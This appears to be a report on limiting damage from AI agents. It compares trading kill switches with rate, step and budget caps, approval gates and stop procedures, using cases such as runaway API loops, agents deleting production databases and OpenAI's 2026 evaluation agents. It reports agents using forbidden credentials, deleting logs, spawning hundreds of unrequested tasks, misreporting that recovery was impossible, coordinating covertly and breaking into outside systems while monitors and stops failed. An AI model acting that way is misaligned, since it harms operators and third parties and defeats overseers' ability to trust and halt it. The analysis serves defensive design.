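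A trading limit can leave a hedge incomplete, just as a throttle can leave an agent's task half-finished. Suppose a firm with a gross limit of $8 million buys $5 million of bank shares and plans to sell short $5 million of shares in similar banks. If both groups fall by 10%, the completed hedge loses nothing. But the limit blocks short sales beyond $3 million, so the same fall costs the firm $200,000.

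The usual solution is to let the firm reduce its risk after the limit has stopped it from adding more, and FIA describes kill switches that work this way. In the example, the firm could sell $2 million of the bank shares it had bought, leaving a smaller but complete hedge with $3 million on each side. For similar reasons, FIA says that a message throttle should never reject a cancellation, and that firms should be able to choose whether an exchange cancels their open orders when the connection drops. One of those orders might be the second half of a hedge.

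This only works if the firm knows what it holds, and Knight's delayed reports made that difficult to know. FIA recommends that firms continually compare their own records with the exchange's record of their trades.

Regulators also allow people to make exceptions. Under the European rules, a firm can send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances if its risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. SEC staff allow a broker to raise a limit after it has blocked orders, provided the broker documents the reason. The European rules also require firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to have another way to manage its remaining positions.

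Warnings can give a firm time to finish or shrink a hedge before the firm reaches its limit. *Market Structure Risk Controls*, from DTCC, the company that clears US share trades, describes alerts at 50%, 70% and 90% of the limit. A breach then cancels all open orders and blocks new ones. At Knight's average pace, a $2 million limit would have gone from half used to fully used in about 0.4 seconds. A $1 billion limit would have taken more than three minutes, long enough for a person to act, but Knight's position would have been far larger by then.

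A firm that fears being disconnected has a reason to set its limits high. Markets Media's *Stronger Trading Safeguards Needed* reported concerns that firms would be reluctant to set a threshold that could cut them off. FIA suggests that a kill switch may be redundant where brokers, traders and exchanges all have adequate checks on orders. Knight's case is a good argument against relying on such checks alone, since its own review had concluded that its controls complied with the rule. An incomplete hedge can be expensive, but the firm in the example would lose $200,000 if the market fell 10%, while Knight lost about that much every 1.2 seconds.

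## Agents stuck in loops, and the caps now built for them

Knight's router spent the firm's money on valid trades that nobody wanted, and an AI agent can do much the same with paid services. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes an agent at a global financial services company that made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour because of one faulty value in a ledger. The calls cost about $50,000. Pogorelec (2026) covered the case for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

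*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that malfunctioned, without being attacked, while reconciling anomalies in a company's accounts. The agent came to a corrupted null value, meaning an empty field where the software expected data, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to force a correction, and each attempt set off more paid calls. It also had permission to write directly to internal billing databases, so it disrupted live transactions.

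The loss is more than 20 times the largest in Khan's catalogue of agents that overran their budgets, but the fault is the same ordinary kind.

### What a cap would have saved

The agent made roughly 250 calls a minute, at about $3.33 each. A rate limit of 30 calls a minute would have limited spending to about $6,000 an hour. A budget of $500 would have ended the run after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds at the agent's actual pace. Churchill recommends a hard ceiling like this, which the system checks before every paid call, because an alert on a billing dashboard would have arrived after the money was spent.

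A cap on attempts, like the one that would have broken Exchange's crash loop, would have been even tighter. With three attempts per ledger entry and one call per attempt, the null value would have cost about $10. Churchill wants an agent to stop and call a person whenever it meets an error it can't resolve. That is sensible for a single task, but it seems excessive to halt a job with thousands of separate ledger entries over one of them.

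The $500 budget would have protected the billing databases less, since an agent can damage many records in 150 calls. The agent only needed to read the accounts and propose corrections, which a person or a second program could then have applied. Without write access, the agent would still have wasted money in the loop, but it would not have changed the transactions.

Churchill also argues that no adversarial testing would have found the fault, since there was no adversary. But an ordinary test might have found it if a tester had given the agent a ledger with a null value and a formatting tool that always failed, then watched for five minutes.

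### Five rented servers and a $6,531 bill

In May 2026 another agent ran up a large bill with far fewer actions. Its operator had given it full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet routing. The network engineer Lan Tian documented the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) summarises it.

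The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits a second, so it could scan at 20 gigabits a second with capacity to spare. Most DN42 members use small rented machines, which a scan at that speed could easily have overwhelmed. The agent then repeatedly applied its template, a file listing everything to rent, and AWS created duplicates. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. AWS eventually reduced it to $1,894. By the DN42 community's estimate, a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

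Five servers of this type normally cost about $260 a day, at about $2.15 an hour each. The bill was 25 times that, so most of it must have come from the duplicates and other charges such as data traffic. A few dozen calls would have been enough to create all the servers, so a limit of 30 calls a minute would have made almost no difference.

Stopping the agent would not have stopped the bill either, because AWS charges for a server until somebody shuts it down. So h, the harm per action in the formula D = h × (b + rT), grows for as long as the server stays up. One remedy is to have every server shut down after a set time, such as two hours, unless somebody extends it. At the average pace of this bill, two hours would have cost about $540. Another remedy is to cap the number of servers running at once. This works like an exposure cap in trading, because shutting down one server makes room for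 another.

A spending budget is harder to enforce here than it was for the accounting agent. AWS's budget tool relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so it acts after the agent has spent the money. In a second example from InfoQ, a three-person agency that usually paid $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for one day. Thieves had stolen its access keys and used them to run AI models.

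AWS's log of actions is much faster and records a server launch within minutes. An operator can set an alert for launches of large servers, or have a program calculate the cost of each rental and deduct it from the budget before allowing the launch. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive server types for the whole account. Each of the agent's servers cost about 300 times as much per hour as a $5-a-month machine, so the same mistakes with small machines would probably have cost tens of dollars.

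### Which loops each cap catches

The table applies six common controls to both cases. It assumes that each step of the accounting agent made one paid call.

| Control | Accounting agent ($50,000) | Rented servers ($6,531) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 calls a minute | About $6,000 in an hour | Almost no effect |
| 100 steps per run | About $330 | Little effect |
| Halt at the third identical call | Works only if the attempts were identical | Stops after two sets of servers, if it ignores their names |
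| 20 minutes per run | About $16,700 | Prevents later rentals, but existing servers keep running |
| $500 budget | $500 | Works if the system prices each rental in advance |
| Ban on starting other agents | No effect | No effect |

A *step cap* ends a run after a fixed number of steps, each a round in which the model chooses an action and receives the result. It works whatever the cause of the loop, so it catches loops in which the agent tries something slightly different each time. The number is hard to choose. An agent that reconciles 2,000 entries at five steps each needs 10,000 steps, and a cap that high would let one bad entry cost more than $30,000. Counting steps separately for each entry solves this, provided the system can recognise the separate parts of the task. The count also has to include any sub-agents' steps, or an agent could reset it by handing over the work.

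*Repeated-call detection* compares each call with recent ones. In the simplest version, the system records each call's tool name and inputs, and halts the run when the same combination appears for the third time. This misses repeated calls whose inputs differ even slightly. AWS requires a separate name for each set of resources that a template creates, so the calls that duplicated the servers probably differed at least in that name. The accounting agent may well have varied its corrections too. A better detector for that case would count failures on the same record, regardless of what the agent had tried.

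A looser comparison flags more loops but also more legitimate work. An agent may have good reason to make the same call every minute to check on a long job. The detector could ignore repeated read-only calls, but then it would miss an agent that pays for the same search a thousand times. It also has to compare each call with perhaps the last 20, because an agent that alternates between two actions never makes the same call twice in a row.

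Time limits are easy to enforce but rather crude. They are most useful against slow loops that stay under every rate limit, such as an agent that retries a failed payment every two minutes. That agent would make 5,040 attempts in a week, but a 20-minute limit would stop it after about ten.

Spending budgets can fail when tasks restart. If a scheduler relaunches a failed task with a fresh $500 each time, 100 relaunches can cost $50,000, so the company also needs a cap on total daily spending. The uncertain price of a model call is a smaller problem, because the system can set aside the highest possible price and return the difference when the call finishes.

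Limits on starting other agents matter when the loop involves those agents. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) describes a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check the user interface of one part of a product. The agent reportedly started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and moved on to login systems, audits and release work. The estimated cost was $78,000, but the evidence for it is thin, partly because the agent deleted most of its logs.

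That is about $94 a task, which might not look unusual, so a per-task budget could have missed the problem. A limit of ten child tasks would have kept the total to about $940 at the same average, as long as those ten could not start tasks of their own.

### Caps in products from GitHub, Microsoft and Amazon

On GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, a *workflow* is a series of steps that runs automatically after some event, such as a user reporting a bug. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes the safeguards for workflows that contain an AI agent. The agent has read-only access. It passes each proposed change to a separate stage, which checks the change, counts it and carries it out. Only one agent job runs at a time for each AI engine.

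When that stage posts a comment or opens a bug report, it does not trigger another workflow. The idea is the same as in Moore's rule against answering automatic mail, and it makes the amplification ratio, m, zero along that route. A workflow can still deliberately start another one or assign a task to an agent, but by default only once each per run. If every run uses the maximum, five rounds add five runs at the default, but 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 runs if an operator raises the maximum to three.

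GitHub correctly describes the result as linear growth, but at m = 1, two workflows that keep starting each other would never stop by themselves. The agent's part of a run lasts at most 20 minutes by default, so if each run took that long, the workflows would complete 72 runs a day between them. The operator can end such a chain by setting a date after which the workflows no longer run, or by requiring a person to approve each start.

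GitHub also imposes a 10-second delay between agent assignments, which nobody can switch off. At the default maximum of one, the delay has no effect because there is no second assignment. At a maximum of three, it adds 20 seconds to each round, but the number of agents still triples.

Operators can limit how often each user triggers a workflow, for example to five times an hour. By default, the limit exempts everyone with permission to change the project's code. This exemption is reasonable for a public project, where strangers can set off an agent by reporting a bug, but it means the limit would not restrain a faulty script running under a maintainer's account.

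Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of programs for controlling agents, relies more on token buckets. It sorts agents into four privilege levels, called rings, and gives more trusted agents larger allowances. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* lists the defaults. The last column shows what an hour of continuous calls would cost at the accounting agent's $3.33 per call.

| Ring | Requests a second | Burst | Cost of an hour at the limit |
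|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100 | 200 | $1.2 million |
| Privileged | 50 | 100 | $600,000 |
| Standard | 20 | 40 | $240,000 |
| Sandbox, for new or untrusted agents | 5 | 10 | $60,000 |

The accounting agent averaged a little over four calls a second, so even the sandbox limit might never have blocked a call. An operator who wants to control spending needs much lower limits.

Operators can change the rates, but changing how many tokens a request uses is more helpful. Suppose each paid call uses all 40 tokens in a standard agent's bucket, while reading a record uses one. The bucket takes two seconds to refill, so the agent can make 30 paid calls a minute and still read records quickly between them.

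The toolkit has a second limiter that combines a bucket for each agent with a shared bucket for all of them. By default, all agents together can make at most 100 requests a second, however many there are, which removes the incentive to start more agents for their fresh buckets. The limiter identifies each agent by a label in the request, so the operator has to make sure an agent can't write its own label. Moving an agent to another ring also gives it a full bucket, which matters if those moves are automated.

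When the second limiter refuses a request, it returns the number of seconds to wait before trying again. But an agent stuck in a loop will still be stuck after the wait, so the operator also needs a rule that ends the run after repeated refusals.

Microsoft's kill switch terminates an agent immediately, records the reason, and reverses any steps in progress. In one of Microsoft's examples, the toolkit stops an agent partway through installing software and undoes the proposed code change, the tests and the trial installation. This helps with the half-finished tasks that throttles tend to leave, but it can't recall an email or recover money already spent on calls. Each use of the switch names one agent and one session, so an operator facing 826 tasks would need a complete list of them.

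In August 2026, Amazon reportedly added rules about sequences of actions to Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. These rules take into account what the agent has already done. One might stop the accounting agent from writing to a record after the formatting tool has failed on it. Another might stop an agent from applying a template again until it has removed the first set of servers. Both would block the first repetition, long before a counter reached its limit. However, somebody has to anticipate each sequence, while a budget also covers loops that nobody foresaw.

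### Instructions compared with enforced limits

An operator can also tell an agent to respect a limit. This takes almost no effort, but even if each agent rarely ignores the instruction, at least one probably will when enough agents receive it. If each of 100 agents has a 2% chance of ignoring it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An enforced limit would stop even an agent that ignored the instruction, provided the agent had no way to change the limit.

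Improvado, a marketing analytics company, had told its agents in their prompt not to use a particular access key for a paid service. One night an agent met an obstacle, found the key in its local environment and used it to continue. The agents spent $1,768, and no alert went off. The instruction had not disabled the key, and the company concluded that the software running the agents should enforce such limits. The simplest way to do so would have been to remove the key from the agents' environment.

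Instructions are still useful alongside a limit. An agent told that it has 20 calls left can save its work and write a note for whoever takes over, while one cut off without warning may leave a database half changed. But the limit must be enforced even if the agent ignores the warning.

According to the chat logs that Lan Tian published, the operator who received the $6,531 bill drew a different lesson, that "next time a better agent is needed." A better agent might well have rented one small server, but it could still have rented the large ones through the same AWS account.

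## Agents that deleted production data in a few commands

Caps on steps and spending can stop a loop because its harm builds up over many actions. They would not have helped two companies whose coding agents deleted a live database in a few commands, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Both companies got their data back, though the second took about three days.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, spent nine days making an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. The app's database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, he had declared a code freeze and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit enforced the freeze.

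The app used the same database for testing and for real records, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent had direct access to the live data. Around 18 July the data disappeared. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message from the agent saying it had run "npm run db:push" without permission. Such commands change a database's structure to match the description in the code. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post for the database tool company Prisma, explains that they are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits.

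The agent's confession is poor evidence of what happened. The agent wrote that the database already looked empty when it ran the command, so something else may have emptied it. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds, but the project was nine days old. Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of events, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out, so the command and the time it took are uncertain.

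The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The agent now cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it, according to Replit's *Development and production*. Changes it makes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the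 user test them on a copy and asks for approval.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the system. Both the test and live versions ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what followed:

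1. The agent met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk.
2. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single "volumeDelete" request. Railway did not ask for confirmation.
4. The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they went too.

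The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway told him on 27 April that it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

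Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete access. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the set-up process had made the widest option the easiest. Crane needed to restrict what a token could do, but these limits mostly restrict where it works. A token limited to the production environment could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

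They also disagreed about backups. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. Backups are much less useful during an outage if the customer can't see or restore them.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route through the company's programming interface (API), which made deletions immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route and now also delays the deletion of backups.

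### Why a rate limit does not help

In the damage bound, D = h × (b + rT), the burst size b must be at least 1 for the limit to allow any action, so the bound can never fall below h, the harm of one action. If Railway had allowed each customer one deletion a day, the bound for those nine seconds would have been 1.0001 × h.

Crane complained that Railway had no cooldown on destructive operations, but a cooldown only delays the second deletion. He contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the database had long since been deleted, so a faster response would not have saved it. The useful controls either reduce h or prevent the action.

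### Reducing the harm of one action

The agent's request would have failed if its token had only allowed changes to domains. An expiry date also helps, because a one-hour token found in an old file would no longer work. Railway's newer connection for agents works roughly this way. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token that isn't stored on disk.

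One forgotten token can defeat this, so an operator has to find and remove every powerful credential the agent could reach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents try other paths after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of the company's own agents, which hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

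Separate test and live systems would have protected Lemkin's data. PocketOS had them, but a token the agent could access worked on both, so the credentials need to be separate too. Prisma adds a check in which each database records its current version, and a planned change runs only if that version is the one the change was planned for. This catches many connections to the wrong database, but not when the test and live databases are at the same version.

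Delayed deletion makes data unavailable at once but erases it only after a set period. If somebody cancels a mistaken deletion during that period, the only harm is a temporary outage. The delay must cover every route to deletion, including the API, and the agent must not be able to shorten it. It must also be longer than people need to notice the mistake. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before many offices reopen. Replit allows seven days to recover a production database that a user has removed.

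An agent can also ruin data without deleting anything, for example by setting every price to zero. The remedy is to keep earlier versions. *Parallax* (2026), a design for agent security, saves a copy of the affected file or database before each overwrite or deletion. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how to restore a production database to an earlier point in time, up to seven days back on Replit's Core plan.

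Backups need different credentials from the data they protect. One simple way to do this is to keep them in a second account where the agent's system can add copies but not delete them. More frequent backups reduce how much work can be lost. With daily backups, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. Staff should also practise restoring backups before an outage happens.

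A dry run lists what a command would do without doing it. Older database tools often refused a dangerous command and then named the option that would override the refusal, so agents added that option. Madden cites a case in which an agent that was told to change one field deleted 87 tables. In Prisma's new version, the refusal lists each operation that would destroy data, and approval covers only those operations. A stricter test is to run the change on a copy of the live database first. Madden has a product to sell, but approving a specific list of operations is safer than approving whatever a command does.

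### How often people approve without looking

Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a stranger, can't be undone. The usual control is for the agent to ask a person first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running most commands, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

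A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Better evidence comes from an Anthropic test in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14*. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

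People usually call this decline approval fatigue. But even fresh testers missed five commands in six, so asking less often would not be enough. The requests themselves are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effects. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script does.

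The PocketOS command contained a volume identifier beginning "3d2c42fb" and no mention of production. Many tired engineers would have approved it. A better approval request would have named the live database, stated that deleting it would also delete the backups, and given the age of the newest separate copy.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving steps to monitoring the work. Monitoring is reasonable for a long coding task, where a person can discard bad code later, but the PocketOS deletion took nine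 seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

Software can review requests instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that does this for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test that people did badly on. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

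### Approving a few actions well

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. If only those actions needed approval, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need eight approvals at that rate. At two minutes each, a person could review those eight in 16 minutes, while reviewing all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, because doing so adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

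There is some evidence that people read more carefully when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but 3% of single requests. They may, however, reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

The 0.8% depends on what counts as irreversible. Anthropic includes an email to a customer, whereas *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a middle category for actions that a later action can offset, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation. The figure also depends on Claude's classifications, which it made by looking at each action in isolation.

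Harm can build up from small approved actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that judging an action may require information beyond the action itself. Copying a customer list into a folder and making a folder public may each be fine, but doing both to the same folder exposes the list. An agent allowed to refund up to $20 at a time without approval can give away $10,000 in 500 refunds.

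This is a good objection to requiring approval only for irreversible actions, but it does little to justify requiring approval for everything. Someone asked to approve 500 separate $20 refunds will probably approve them all. It works better to keep a running total and show a person the whole list once refunds reach, say, $200 in a day. The request to make the folder public should include what the agent has recently put there.

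The agent must also be unable to approve its own request. Crane suggested that Railway require users to type the volume's name, or confirm by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so a message to somebody's phone is a much stronger check, provided the agent can't read the message.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions by reversibility into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default asks for approval for R2 and above. An action's class also depends on what recovery options are in place. For example, Railway volumes deleted from the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while on the same day deletions through the API took effect immediately. Reversibility doesn't measure severity, so Huang and Zhou also consider how much damage a mistake would do.

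A workable rule combines reversibility with reach, meaning the number of people or systems that would feel the effects before anyone could undo them:

- If the operator can undo the action alone and its reach is small, the agent may go ahead.
- If the operator can undo it but its reach is wide, the agent does a dry run or a small batch, and a person approves the rest.
- If the operator can't fully undo it but its reach is small, the agent may act after a short delay and within a daily budget. Beyond the budget, a person decides.
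- If the operator can't undo it and its reach is wide, a person approves each action, or the agent has no permission to take it.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a document with saved versions | Yes | One document | Go ahead |
| Change 5,000 prices in an online shop | Yes, but not orders already placed | Every shopper | Try ten, then ask |
| Email one customer | No, but a correction can follow | One person | Hold for ten minutes, with a daily cap |
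| Pay a $40 invoice | Only if the recipient returns the money | One supplier | Allow within a daily budget |
| Send a newsletter to 20,000 people | No | 20,000 people | Ask every time |
| Erase a live database and its backups | No | Every customer | No permission |

The operator should treat an action as irreversible when its category is unclear. A script should go in the row for the most harmful thing it can do. The agent should not classify actions itself, because it may be wrong about what they will affect. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system.

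## Detection without a working stop: OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI was twice alerted early to problems with its own agents but took a long time to stop them. In July, agents it was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, two weeks after an alert about the same series of tests. In September an automatic shutdown failed, and an agent ran for two and a half hours after the alert.

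The dates of the July alerts come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The figures on scale come mainly from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days, joined by a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts and described those agents as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI's response was outside the investigation's scope, so the account of what its staff knew and decided comes from the company itself.

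### Alerts and stops before and after the attack

OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. The company had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But since May, some of its agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software repository, first in training and later in tests.

| Date (UTC) | Warning | Response |
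|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No stop reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert, which responders trace to ExploitGym and its message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert, after the agents' traffic made the repository unavailable late on 4 July | OpenAI takes the repository offline, brings up a rebuilt one on 6 July and resumes the evaluations on 7 July |
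| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders begin stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence links OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI blocks the evaluation entirely |

The first message in the rebuilt repository dates from 16:01 on 8 July, less than two days after the evaluations resumed. The behaviour probably came back with the model, because OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use, and replacing the repository could not undo that training. On the ARPANET, by contrast, restarted nodes picked up the bad updates again from their neighbours.

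Another agent set up the main board that evening, and within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found over 90% joined in quickly. A post on the board could reach all of them, so its fan-out was in the hundreds. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

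OpenAI did not end the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week later.

### Counting by agent and counting by repository

The 1,200 agents sent the 70,000 messages and files over roughly 123 hours, an average of about 58 per agent. At that average, an agent active the whole time would have sent about one every two hours. Many agents ran for a shorter time, but one that sent all 58 in a single day would have averaged only 2.4 an hour.

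A limit of ten messages an hour per agent would therefore have blocked very few messages. It would have allowed 1,200 agents to send 12,000 an hour in total, about 21 times the actual average of 570. A much lower limit on requests to the repository would have interfered with normal work, since an agent installing its tools may need to make dozens of requests in a few minutes.

Some agents were far busier than average. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments between agents. But METR puts the coordinator's total in the hundreds over about three days, and even 500 would be only about seven an hour.

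Checking agents at random would also have been a slow way to find the problem, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, according to METR. If 20,000 were running on the first evening, when about 50 had joined the board, a reviewer who read the transcripts of 50 randomly chosen agents would have had about a 12% chance of finding one that had joined.

A count for the whole repository would have revealed much more. These agents should not have been exchanging any messages, but they exchanged over a thousand on the first evening. An alarm set at 100 messages an hour would probably have gone off more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The counter would have to distinguish messages from ordinary requests for software, or at least compare the repository's use with that of a normal day.

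The alarm would also need a threshold far below the repository's capacity. The shared limit in Microsoft's toolkit, at its default of 100 requests a second, would allow 360,000 messages an hour, more than 600 times the actual average. OpenAI got a warning from the total traffic when the repository failed on 4 July, but by then agents had held administrator access to it for eight days.

A count per repository can help people notice a problem sooner. It would have made little difference on 27 June, when responders already knew about the message board and the run continued anyway.

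### The three parts of stop time

Stop time is the total time taken to detect the harm, decide how to respond and halt the agent. OpenAI had trouble with a different step in each incident.

On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, so the failure was in the decision. OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

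On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. OpenAI seems to have spent most of that time investigating. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Stopping the runs then took much longer. OpenAI did not fully block new runs of the evaluation until 20 July. By 23 July its staff had reported that everything using the family of models involved was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running, with little traffic.

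The automatic stop failed on 20 September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, summarises the incident report that OpenAI published five days later. OpenAI had announced on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, that it would disclose such cases. An agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment meant to be offline and began consulting another organisation's chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the first query got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

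Detection was fast by the standards of that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) mentions that one of Anthropic's models gained access to another organisation's systems and nobody noticed for months.

The stop time in September was about 162 minutes. Instant detection would have cut it by 12 minutes, while an automatic stop that took effect as soon as the alert fired would have cut it by 150. Under the earlier example's limit, which allows a burst of 20 actions and then 30 a minute, an agent could take 4,880 actions in 162 minutes and 380 in 12 minutes.

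Stan does not break down the 147 minutes after the acknowledgement. Staff must have spent some of that time noticing that the run was still active, and some deciding what to do or carrying out the manual stop. An operator needs a separate figure for each step, because a better monitor would not help staff who lack permission to act, and permission would not help if the switch is broken.

### What OpenAI changed

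After the July incident, OpenAI removed the shared repository from the environment and restricted network access with two independent layers of controls. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions had focused on internal coding agents, and the company also extended that monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models.

OpenAI's August report sets a target for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, the system pages somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They may also end an experiment themselves. OpenAI was still building a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company and an automatic stop for when nobody answers a page.

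Together the two targets allow an hour, or 1,820 actions at the rates in the example. The report sets no target for the third part, the time from the decision until activity stops. In September the alert arrived well within the first target. The manual stop came 150 minutes after the alert, five times the 30 minutes allowed for a decision, assuming that an escape to the internet counted as a severe alert.

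OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left enough time to stop them, but so did the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The new rule on pausing is probably the more important change, because it requires staff to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), work would resume only after the company had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh training run with further alignment improvements instead of resuming training of the model involved. These conditions were stricter than in July, when the evaluations restarted two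 days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over the repository.

### Authority to stop

The person who receives the alert should be able to stop the activity without finding a manager first. They also need a rule for when to stop it. Knight's staff could have disconnected their router at any time, but they had no written procedure for deciding when to.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule still depends on what counts as a false alert. On 27 June, responders might have called the alert false because it seemed to have an innocent explanation in a security test that was bound to generate suspicious activity. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Such a list would have required staff to escalate the message board even if they thought it harmless.

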